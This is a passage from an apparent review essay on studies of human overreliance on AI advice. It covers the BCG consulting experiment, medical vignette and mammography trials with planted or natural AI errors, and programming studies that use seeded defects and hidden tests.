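The academic paper describes the prompting overview as videos and documents on using GPT-4 effectively. Candelon and colleagues report that, in about 30 minutes, participants learned good practices, saw an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning, were told not to rely on it heavily for this kind of problem, and practised on the case they had just solved. They then did worse than the people who had received no training.

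The evidence that the training itself did harm is weak. Among participants with GPT-4, the trained group did 10.6 percentage points worse than the untrained group. If the training had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in 8% to 10% of such experiments, depending on the analysis (p = 0.08 to 0.10). The margin of error runs from the trained group doing about 22 points worse to about 1 point better. The training therefore almost certainly did not help much on this case, but it may have made no difference. BCG's statement that trained participants did "considerably worse" describes the averages accurately but sounds more certain than the data allow.

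Candelon and colleagues suggest that training made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. This would fit the fact that the trained group finished almost five minutes sooner than the untrained one, a difference much less likely to be due to chance. The practice session may also have weakened the warning, since a consultant who hears that GPT-4 can fail at reasoning and then watches it answer a familiar case fluently may remember the answer better than the warning. The published accounts do not report whether GPT-4 solved the practice case.

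An appendix to the working paper measured how much of GPT-4's text people kept:

retainment = 1 − (character edits between the answer and the closest AI reply ÷ length of the longer text)

A retainment score of 1 means the person submitted GPT-4's reply word for word. The most common average was about 0.87, and trained participants tended to keep more than untrained ones. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that training may have taught people to get replies worth keeping, or may have made them more willing to give up their own judgment, but they could not tell which. They measured retainment only on the shoe tasks, where people who copied more of GPT-4's text tended to get higher marks. The Kleding brand case needs its own measure, because keeping GPT-4's text was often a bad strategy there.

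The training also combined prompting advice, a warning and practice, so even a clear difference between the groups would not have shown which of these caused it. Giving one group only the warning would test whether warnings work.

### How good was the case?

The case resembles real consulting work. A senior BCG executive called the tasks "very much in line with part of the daily activities" of the participants, and 11 of the firm's partners confirmed that the skills the tasks require matter for hiring and promotion. Consultants normally have to reconcile figures with what managers say about them, so the trap seems fair.

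The comparison group is another strength. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, which left plenty of room for GPT-4 to lower accuracy. The first case may have helped them, since it also came with a spreadsheet and interviews and would have reminded participants to use both. The consultants with GPT-4 had the same reminder, which makes their lower score more striking.

Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, doubts that a business case like this has a correct answer. The high unaided score is good evidence against this, because consultants choosing among three brands would be unlikely to agree so often if the evidence were evenly balanced. But they share an employer and its way of analysing companies, which could also lead them to agree. The published appendix includes the instructions but not the spreadsheet or the interviews, so outsiders cannot check how clearly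 the interviews point to one brand.

The researchers also left out some measurements that would have made the result easier to interpret. They did not ask whether consultants expected GPT-4 to solve the case, so it is a reasonable assumption, but still an assumption, that the case looked routine. They also did not report how many of the wrong memos recommended the same brand as GPT-4. Finally, they did not include a matched routine version of the case, and the shoe tasks can't serve as one because they differ from the brand case in subject, format and scoring.

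A more basic limitation is that only one task was designed to make GPT-4 fail, so the 19-point fall may be much larger or smaller than on other cases it would get wrong. The fall also doesn't measure the average effect of AI on consulting work, since the researchers had to search for a case that GPT-4 would fail.

Before the experiment began, the researchers preregistered its design, groups, outcomes and main analyses, but their plan did not describe the tasks in detail or mention a jagged frontier. Preregistration therefore protects against choosing a convenient outcome or analysis afterwards, but does little to prevent choosing a convenient case. The pretests make it believable that the researchers chose this case in advance. The frontier is best understood as their interpretation of the results, and two sets of tasks are too few to map its shape.

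Nearly two thirds of the consultants with GPT-4 chose the right brand, including 60% of the trained group, so the results do not support the idea that professionals accept whatever an AI produces. Some may have ignored a wrong recommendation, while others may have prompted GPT-4 until it gave the right one.

### Later office-work experiments

The analyses of working styles and persuasion appeared in 2025 and 2026, but they reuse conversations from the 2023 experiment, so all of this evidence concerns the Kleding brands. They don't show whether the experiment's result would happen again with another case or model, but they help to explain it. For example, *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) reports that asking GPT-4 to check its own work sometimes left consultants more convinced of a wrong answer.

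In a second large BCG experiment (Sack, Krayer and colleagues, *GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities*, 2024), consultants without specialist training had 90 minutes for each of three data-science tasks that the AI could not fully automate. On a task that involved writing code to clean data, those with AI scored 86% of the benchmark set by professional data scientists, 49 points more than those without it (BCG, *Pushing GenAI's Limits to Expand Capabilities*, 2024). But an AI can be unable to finish a task alone without giving a convincing wrong answer. A user can see that an incomplete program needs more work, whereas the Kleding memo looked finished. In the task closest to a test of overreliance, consultants had to judge whether statistical results from ChatGPT were meaningful.

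*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks and compares how well models do work themselves with how well they assist a worker. On three of seven tasks, the unaided worker ranked above every assisted one, and only one model's guidance was better than none on average, so harm from assistance is not limited to one case from 2023. However, a ranking of finished work does not show whether the worker accepted a specific error or lost time on unhelpful advice. The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues controlled the errors, but it measured how much people would pay to use the tool, not whether they accepted its mistakes.

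A closer successor to the BCG experiment would use a dozen or more business cases, each paired with a similar routine case, and record which recommendation the model gave each participant. BCG's interview cases would be a good place to start, because the people who wrote them have already worked out the answers and know how well unaided candidates do.

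## Medicine: case descriptions with planted errors

Medical researchers have an easier start than the consulting researchers did because medicine already has many practice cases with known answers. Each case, or vignette, is a short written description of a patient's medical history, examination findings and first test results. In a typical reliance experiment, doctors diagnose about six vignettes with AI advice available, which is correct for some vignettes and contains a planted error for others. Other doctors then score the answers without knowing who saw which advice.

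### A trial on ordinary cases

Much of the scoring method comes from a trial that planted no errors, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). The trial gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six cases. Half could use GPT-4, and all could use their normal reference sources. The cases described real patients and came from a set of 105 that had never been public, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data. Four of the researchers picked the final six, avoiding very rare diseases and cases with only a few plausible diagnoses. They also replaced giveaway terms with plain descriptions, so "livedo reticularis", for example, became a purple, red, lacy rash.

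Each doctor listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then named the most likely one and up to three next steps. Each plausible diagnosis earned one point, and the evidence for it and the evidence against it earned up to two points each. The final diagnosis was also worth only two points, and the graders did not penalise sensible reasoning about a wrong diagnosis. Someone who accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI and defends it well can therefore still earn many of the points, so a study of overreliance should report the final diagnosis separately.

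The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a margin of error from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This looks more like underreliance than overreliance, since doctors who copied GPT-4's answers would apparently have done better. But the 92% comes from only three runs, with a prompt the researchers had refined. The doctors wrote their own prompts, so they may have received worse answers.

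The trial provides almost no evidence about how doctors handle wrong advice. If GPT-4 suggested a wrong diagnosis in 5% of the 125 cases that doctors completed with it, there were only about six chances to observe overreliance. Even if the doctors had accepted all six wrong diagnoses, the overall score would hardly have changed.

### Errors in three cases out of six

From June to August 2025, a team at Lahore University of Management Sciences ran a trial with planted errors that used the same kind of scoring. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results for 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes for six vignettes and were free to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For 22 of the doctors,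 the recommendations for three vignettes contained deliberate errors. The other 22 saw the unmodified recommendations.

According to Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), a registration of the trial, GPT-4o itself generated the flawed information. This is steered advice, though the researchers chose which cases would be wrong. A second registration from the same university, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, specifies errors that are subtle and clinically significant but that trained doctors should be able to identify. The best way to confirm that doctors can identify an error is to tell a few of them that the recommendation contains one and see whether they can find it.

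| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% margin of error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall reasoning score** | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| **Correct top diagnosis** | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, doctors offered the flawed advice got about 62% of the altered cases right, compared with 90.5% for the other group, a gap of about 29 points, or 37 using the adjusted difference. The effect on doctors who read the flawed advice may have been larger, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

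However, the gap combines the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice, because the comparison group had correct advice rather than none. If doctors working alone would have got 75% of the altered cases right, then correct advice raised accuracy by about 16 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 13. If they would have got 85% right, wrong advice lowered it by 23 points. The trial had no unaided group, so the two effects cannot be measured separately. A third group of 22 doctors working without advice would have made this possible at little extra cost.

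The trial did not test whether AI training helps, because every participant had been trained. It shows only that these three errors could still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training, and three errors are too few to represent the mistakes a medical chatbot might make.

### A coloured warning

The same university, Lahore University of Management Sciences, planned a follow-up trial to test whether a behavioural nudge would make doctors more careful. The trial's registration, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, describes six vignettes with recommendations pre-generated by ChatGPT-5.1, three of them containing deliberate flaws in clinical reasoning. Doctors read the recommendations on a website instead of chatting with the model, so differences in prompting skill cannot affect what they see.

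The nudge has two parts. The top of the panel shows doctors how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical datasets. Below that, a colour shows how confident three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) are in this recommendation. Red means their average confidence is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange means it is above that but below 100%, and green means all three are 100% confident. If the usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85%, and the signal would be red.

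Planted errors could make this nudge look better than it is. A strong model gets few ordinary vignettes wrong, which is presumably why the researchers plant errors. But if GPT-5.1 can solve a case, it can probably also detect that a planted answer is wrong, and the signal will turn red. When the model makes a natural error, its confidence may be as high as usual, and the other two models may make the same mistake. The colours would then mislead doctors when they most need a warning. Running the same three models on a collection of natural errors, without any doctors, would show how often this happens.

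### Imaging studies that set the pattern

Radiologists did experiments of this kind before chatbots were common. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

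| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers did much better, but even the very experienced ones misclassified more than half of the mammograms for which the system gave wrong advice. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow the system when it suggested too high a category.

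*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, credits this study with strong internal validity because it compares each reader with themselves. That seems generous, because each reader saw the right and wrong suggestions on different mammograms, and Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not measure how the radiologists did without AI. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to classify, that would explain part of the 60-point gap for inexperienced readers. The difference between experience levels is more convincing, since all three groups did almost equally well when the advice was right.

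Later in 2023, Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues published *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, which did include a baseline for accuracy without AI. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two of the vignettes came without AI predictions to provide this baseline, according to Physician's Weekly (2023).

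The researchers made some of the AI models systematically biased instead of changing individual answers. Biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, to 61.7%, which puts the baseline at 73%. Accurate models with explanations raised accuracy 4.4 points above the baseline. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that accuracy was still only 63.9% when biased predictions came with explanations, which should in principle have exposed the bias. The improvement over biased predictions alone could be due to chance.

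*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, a newer study by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, reached a different conclusion about explanations. Six radiologists reviewed 200 mammograms with ratings from a real AI. The researchers moved 30% of these ratings by a single category to keep the errors plausible, as AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes. The radiologists followed the altered rating 36.1% of the time when they saw it first, and switched to it 33.9% of the time when they rated the mammogram before seeing it. Explanations, in the form of maps of the areas that had influenced the AI, reduced both rates to about 17%.

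Planting errors this way is easy and keeps them subtle, but a radiologist might have chosen the neighbouring category anyway, and changing a rating that was already wrong can make it right. Researchers therefore need to check every altered rating against the true diagnosis. The maps may also have revealed the errors. If the researchers changed a rating from "probably harmless" to "suspicious" but left the map as it was, the two would no longer match. A natural error would come with a matching map and might be harder to spot.

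### Errors that the AI made by itself

Several studies from 2026 don't plant errors. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The researchers chose the cases to include 14 cancers that the system misses and 14 healthy women whom it wrongly flags. Pathology results or three years of follow-up established which women had cancer.

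The typical reader found about 10 of the 14 cancers that the AI misses when working alone, but only 5 or 6 with the AI. This result meets two of the hardest requirements for an overreliance study, because the errors are natural ones by a product in actual use and the same readers had found most of the cancers unaided. The AI marked nothing suspicious on the cancer, though it did not call the image healthy, and the readers seem to have looked less carefully as a result. Eye tracking supports this, but the fixation rate fell only slightly, from 0.47 to 0.44 per second.

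Surprisingly, readers did better with the AI even on the healthy women it wrongly flagged. They were right 39% of the time with it and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such mammogram, on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone and only two did with the AI.

A less alarming explanation for both results is that the readers may have become more reluctant to call anyone back in the second round, which would make them miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. The AI could have caused this, but so could the order, since everyone read without AI first. One could check whether they also found fewer of the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly. A better design would have half the readers start with the AI.

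Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, kept GPT-4's own errors in a study of 101 US radiologists, who diagnosed 20 cases with scans. Some had no AI, while others saw a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over no AI. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists with the reasoning followed it 30.4% of the time. Those with the ranked list gave the wrong first diagnosis 63.3% or 80.0% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong.

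Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors catch errors. The evidence is weaker than the number of radiologists suggests, because GPT-4 made different errors in each format. It was wrong on 4 of the 20 cases with reasoning and on 7 with the ranked list, so the acceptance rates are based on different and very small sets of cases. When the researchers kept only the cases where all formats were right or all were wrong, the advantage of reasoning was no longer significant. Much of the benefit of reasoning may have come from GPT-4 being right more often in that format. Writing a bare answer, a list and a chain of reasoning for the same wrong diagnosis would separate the effect of format from that of accuracy, but the errors would no longer be natural.

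In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 exam-style questions, then saw an answer from an assistant that cites medical sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The assistant was wrong on roughly one question in eight. That error rate is closer to ordinary use than the half or third in most studies, but it left only 48 of the 736 decisions in which the doctor was right and the assistant was wrong.

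In 17 of those 48 decisions, the doctor gave up the right answer. Doctors did so in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a citation supported the wrong answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they saw no support. Chanda and colleagues had told them to judge the citations separately from the answer, but people who find an answer convincing may still be more likely to see support for it. Showing the same wrong answer with or without its citations, at random, would measure how much the citations themselves contribute.

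The pilot study *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) is less informative. In it, 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses for one case before and after using a chatbot. Afterward, 65 students' rankings improved and 26 students' rankings got worse, and both groups reported more influence from the AI than the other 94 students did. The researchers call this consistent with automation bias, but they did not control what the chatbot advised, and some students would have changed their rankings after a second look at the case without any AI.

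### Medical questions that models get wrong

GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, answered 92.7% of 2,207 multiple-choice dermatology questions correctly in tests by Chanda and colleagues. It scored 77.1% on 437 questions based on case reports from 2025 or later, which it could not have seen in training. These questions required typed answers, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Both scores also leave out more than half of the original questions, because the researchers kept only those for which their search tool found enough evidence. GPT-5 may have done worse on the rest.

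New case reports are therefore a promising source of errors, but not of deceptively hard items. Journals tend to publish unusual cases, and a doctor who reads about a strange rash in a patient with a rare genetic disorder will not expect a chatbot to get it right.

A case that breaks a familiar pattern is a better candidate. For example, a woman has an ordinary bladder infection, which is usually treated with the antibiotic nitrofurantoin, but blood results later in the case show that her kidneys have nearly stopped working. This makes the drug less effective and more dangerous. The routine twin is the same case with normal kidney results. Altered exam questions work the same way. As with the note in the brand trap, a leading model would probably miss the kidney result only in a long file, such as 80 pages of hospital records, where a doctor might miss it too.

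Another approach keeps the medical facts the same and changes what people say about them. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* turned 1,273 US licensing exam cases into conversations with simulated patients. An ordinary conversation changed accuracy by no more than 6 points compared with a single question, but all six models became markedly less accurate when the patient favoured a wrong diagnosis. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports that models given short cases designed to trigger ten known biases were often more biased than practising doctors.

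Such failures suit reliance research because they can arise in ordinary cases, such as a patient who is sure that her chest pain is indigestion. They also complicate the research because the doctor can help produce the wrong advice. If one doctor mentions the patient's theory and the assistant agrees, another doctor who leaves it out will get a better answer. Showing every doctor the same recorded reply avoids this problem, but the study then can't observe how the doctor's input affects the advice, which is the most interesting part of the process.

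### What a written case leaves out

Critics of these experiments object that a vignette lacks most of the checks in real care. The doctor cannot ask the patient another question, examine them again or wait to see whether the treatment works, and someone else has already chosen which facts to include. In a hospital, a blood test, a colleague or a pharmacist may expose a wrong diagnosis before it harms the patient. The 29-point gap in the Lahore trial therefore doesn't mean that 29 more patients in every hundred would be harmed.

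This is a good reason not to turn the results into predictions about patients, but a weaker reason to doubt that doctors accept wrong advice, because real care also has pressures that a vignette lacks. The Lahore doctors had more than 12 minutes per case and no patients waiting. Rohan Khera of Yale and co-authors warned in an editorial about Jabbour's study that the usual time pressure on clinicians would probably make such errors worse. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, adds that doctors may become less vigilant if an AI rarely makes mistakes, whereas most experiments contain many.

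Vignette studies could also measure one of the missing checks better by reporting how many doctors ordered the test that would rule out the wrong diagnosis in the altered cases. The scoring scheme includes next steps, and a doctor who accepts the wrong diagnosis but orders that test will probably discover the mistake. The count would therefore give a rough idea of how many errors would go undetected.

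Evidence from real care is mixed, partly because it concerns different behaviour. In a Swedish screening trial with about 55,000 women, an AI acted as a third reader beside two radiologists. DOTmed reports that doctors recalled only 4.6% of the women whom the AI alone had flagged, compared with 14.2% of those whom only a radiologist had flagged. These doctors appear to have trusted the AI's alarms too little, but the figures don't show how they responded when it flagged nothing. The readers in the study by Taib and colleagues also resisted false alarms, but they made mistakes when the AI raised no alarm. A radiologist could easily ignore the AI's alarms and also miss cancers that it fails to flag, and a screening programme would notice the ignored alarms much sooner than the missed cancers.

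*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for copying in a trial with real patients. A statistical classifier could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This is decent evidence that the doctors were not pasting in the chatbot's assessments, but much weaker evidence against overreliance, because a doctor can accept a wrong suggestion and write it up in their own words, and a handful of such cases would not change the notes as a whole.

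No ethics committee would let researchers plant errors in real patients' care, so these studies have to be somewhat artificial. Simulated consultations are a reasonable compromise. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an assistant that made spoken suggestions while the doctor was still questioning the patient, and notes that most earlier randomised evidence came from fixed written cases. Researchers could have such an assistant suggest a wrong diagnosis halfway through the consultation, while the doctor could still ask the question that would expose it.

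## Programming: code that runs but is wrong

A programmer can check an answer by running the code, whereas a doctor reading a vignette cannot try the treatment. A crash is obvious, so a deceptively hard programming item needs a defect that does not show up in the checks participants are likely to make. They are most likely to run any tests that come with the task, which call the code with known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

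### Seeded defects and hidden tests

A seeded defect is a fault that researchers deliberately put into working code. They can write it by hand or use a tool for mutation testing, a method programmers normally use to find gaps in their tests. The tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as replacing "less than or equal to" with "less than". If the tests still pass on an altered copy, the tests probably have a gap.

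A reliance study needs visible tests that participants can run and hidden tests that the researcher uses as the answer key. An altered copy of the original program that passes every visible test but fails a hidden one is a candidate item. Someone has to inspect any copy that passes both sets, because the change may have no effect on the program's behavior or the hidden tests may miss an error.

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) asked students to write 11 functions for a program. They gave the students 11 basic tests and withheld another 43 that covered edge cases and invalid inputs. Because a bug in one function can make another function's tests fail, the researchers tested each student's function alongside their own correct versions of the others. They also excluded functions that students had not touched, because the starter code always returned an error and so could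 pass tests where an error was the correct result.

Hidden tests can score hundreds of answers in seconds. But seeded defects, like other scripted advice, can be unrealistic. A late-2026 model would probably rarely confuse "less than" with "less than or equal to" in a short function. Researchers can use the same visible and hidden tests to find natural errors instead. They have the model write code for many tasks and keep whatever passes the visible tests but fails a hidden one.

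### A date range without its last day

Suppose a hotel wants a function that lists all bookings from a first date to a last date, including both. The assistant writes this:

```
def bookings_between(bookings, first, last):
    return [b for b in bookings if first <= b.date < last]
```

The second comparison should be `<=`. With `<`, a report for 1 to 31 March leaves out the 31st.

| Test | Booking date | Correct result | Assistant's code |
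|---|---|---|---|
| **Visible** | 28 February | Left out | Passes |
| **Visible** | 1 March | Included | Passes |
| **Visible** | 15 March | Included | Passes |
| **Visible** | 2 April | Left out | Passes |
| **Hidden** | 31 March | Included | Fails |
| **Hidden** | 1 April | Left out | Passes |

The visible tests cover the first day, so a participant could easily assume they cover the last day too. The hidden test for 1 April catches bad repairs, such as both changing the comparison to `<=` and adding a day to the end date.

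Suppose 100 people receive this function and may edit it before they submit it.

| What they did | People |
|---|---|
| Accepted it unchanged | 55 |
| Edited something else and left the defect in | 10 |
| Noticed the defect but did not repair it correctly | 7 |
| Noticed the defect and repaired it correctly | 28 |

Of the participants, 55% accepted the code unchanged, 35% noticed the defect and 28% repaired it correctly. The researcher gets the first figure by comparing files and the last from the hidden tests. Noticing is harder to establish because it requires some sign, such as a message to the assistant or a failing test that the participant wrote. The ten people who only renamed a variable or added a comment also accepted the defect, so the raw acceptance rate is 65%.

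An unaided group should write the same function from the same brief. If 75 of its 100 members pass the hidden tests, the net harm is 47 percentage points. Another group could receive the correct version, which would show how many people try to fix code that was already correct.

An experienced programmer who reads the line will probably spot this defect. In a subtler version, the code uses `<=` and looks right, but each booking has a time as well as a date. The software treats "31 March" as midnight at the start of that day, so it drops a booking for 3 p.m. that day. A visible test with a booking at midnight would still pass.

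### Two security experiments from 2022

The best-known experiments on programmers and AI concern security, where code can work as intended and still let an attacker in. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, two thirds of them undergraduates, up to two hours for a set of short tasks, five of which they scored. Of the 47, 33 could use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and everyone could search the web.

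| Task | Secure solutions with AI (33 people) | Secure solutions without AI (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| **Encrypt and decrypt text (Python)** | 21% | 43% |
| **Sign a message (Python)** | 3% | 21% |
| **Open files from one folder only (Python)** | 12% | 29% |
| **Add a row to a database (JavaScript)** | 36% | 50% |
| **Write a number with commas (C)** | 21% | 14% |

In the folder task, the assistant often checked only that the file's path began with "/safedir". The path "/safedir/../passwords" passes this check but leads out of the folder. Like the date-range function, this code works on every ordinary input, but it fails on the path an attacker would try.

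On every task, people with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. On the folder task, those who wrote insecure code rated their trust in the AI at 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.5 among those whose code was secure.

The evidence that the assistant made code less secure is weaker than its fame suggests. Perry and colleagues call the difference significant, but their analysis of all five tasks together falls just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.056). For the database task, they report in the text that 7% of the comparison group wrote code open to a common attack, but their results table gives 21%. The group had only 14 people, so these figures correspond to one person and three, and the reported significance for this task depends on the lower figure being correct.

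Sandoval and colleagues came to a more reassuring conclusion. Their 58 students had two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C, and half of them got suggestions from a smaller Codex model as they typed. Severe security bugs per line of code were at most 10% more common with the AI, the margin the researchers had chosen as tolerable. This result was significant for all functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but not quite for those that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06), which are the ones most likely to go into use. The AI group had 2.21 severe bugs per compiled function, slightly more than the other group's 2.09.

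A small overall difference can also hide much accepted bad advice. Of the bugs in the AI group's programs, 36% came from suggestions that students had accepted, some with edits. One serious bug, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, ended up in 24 students' programs, and in 17 of those it first appeared in a suggestion. But students typed 60% of the code and 63% of the bugs themselves, so the suggestions were about as faulty as their own work.

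The two experiments' results are more alike than their conclusions suggest. Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm on their only C task, where nobody copied the assistant's code directly. They found harm on tasks that required choosing a safe encryption method or a safe way to query a database, where a participant who searched the web might have come across a warning. Handling memory safely in C is difficult for everyone, so working without the assistant gave students less of an advantage. Perry's assistant also ran on a stronger model and wrote whole answers on request, while Sandoval's offered short completions to students who mostly knew C and had plenty of time.

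Both experiments used models that are now outdated. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) tested software utilities with random input and found that the versions written by AI agents failed less often than the standard human-written ones.

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers do one Java task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without it. On the harder task, 20 of 22 people with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it. But no solution was fully secure in either group, and developers said their solution was not fully secure in only 11 of 88 self-assessments. Because no one produced a fully secure solution without Copilot, the share of fully secure solutions could not have been lower with it, so this measure could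 not have revealed any overreliance.

### Programmers checking AI-written code

The security experiments did not control what the assistant suggested, so they do not give an overall acceptance rate for wrong code. Experiments that give programmers AI-written code with known defects are still rare. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that formal research on how developers oversee software agents is lacking, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of automation bias among people who review AI-written code.

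The coding-agent study by Dissanayake and colleagues comes closest to the design described here. Each participant had an agent write six Python functions for a gym. Two had a hidden defect that the visible checks didn't catch, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects that had usable results.

| Function | Hidden defect | Fixed |
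|---|---|---|
| **Merge overlapping classes** | Also merges classes that are back to back | 1 of 12 |
| **List who attended each class** | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 |
| **Report each machine's status** | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 |
| **Order the waiting list** | Keeps a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| **Merge tags, ignoring capitals** | Separates them again when sorting | 6 of 12 |
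| **Total each member's bill** | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 |

The defect people missed most often resembles the date-range error. It uses `<=` where the code needed `<`. A study that used only this function would have reported that programmers miss nearly all defects, while one that used only the billing function would have reported that they catch most of them.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, but they examined a risk that the requirements raised in only 40. Their checks produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, and they recognised what it meant in 30 of these. So the most common failure was not knowing what to test. When participants missed a defect, they still rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

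Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results for the first half. One participant said these results suggested there might be a trap, so the first figure is probably closer to what would happen in ordinary work. The study had no unaided group, so it cannot show how many people would have merged back-to-back classes in code they wrote themselves.

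*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) used natural errors. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it is not. The study used 26 short functions for which GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written both a correct assertion and an incorrect one. In an online survey, 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, each judged ten assertions.

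The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with about the same confidence. If the assertions are treated as advice, they accepted 74% of the right advice and 51% of the wrong advice. In signal detection theory, this gives a d′ of about 0.6, which means they could tell the two apart, but not well. For a function that finds the elements two lists have in common, 92% recognised the correct assertion, but only 10% recognised the incorrect one, which failed only when the first list contained duplicates. Adding an explanation in plain English did not help, and programmers were more confident with an incomplete explanation than with none.

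Kaufman and colleagues also compared the programmers' ratings of how completely a correct assertion described its function with a mutation-based score, which measures how many altered versions of the function the assertion would catch. The two were only weakly correlated (0.18). People who read a test and find it thorough may therefore be relying on a test that would miss many bugs.

A design that is easier to build puts the wrong advice into ordinary coding. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 students a tool that completes a line of code when they press the tab key. It sometimes offered a line that did the opposite of what they needed, such as counting down instead of up. Students who accepted more suggestions also accepted more of these bad ones (a correlation of 0.73). This is almost bound to happen, because someone who accepts everything also accepts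 all the bad lines. Comparing each student's acceptance of bad lines with their acceptance of good ones would be more informative.

Telling reviewers that a colleague used AI may make little difference to how they rate the code. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), developers reviewed four pieces of code, three of which had seeded bugs. The code author's job title biased their ratings, but a label disclosing AI use did not.

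### Speed and learning are different outcomes

The most famous disappointing result about AI and programming is about speed, though news reports often treat any such result as evidence of overreliance. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers believed afterwards that it had saved them 20% of their time.

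That misjudgment is striking, but it concerns time saved, not whether the code is correct. A developer who inspects every suggestion and throws away half of them will be slow without overrelying, and one who accepts everything may finish early with a program full of bugs.

The slowdown may also be out of date. In a follow-up by the same AI evaluation organisation (METR, 2026), tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers and 4% less for 47 new ones, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considers the estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% said they kept some tasks out of the study for this reason.

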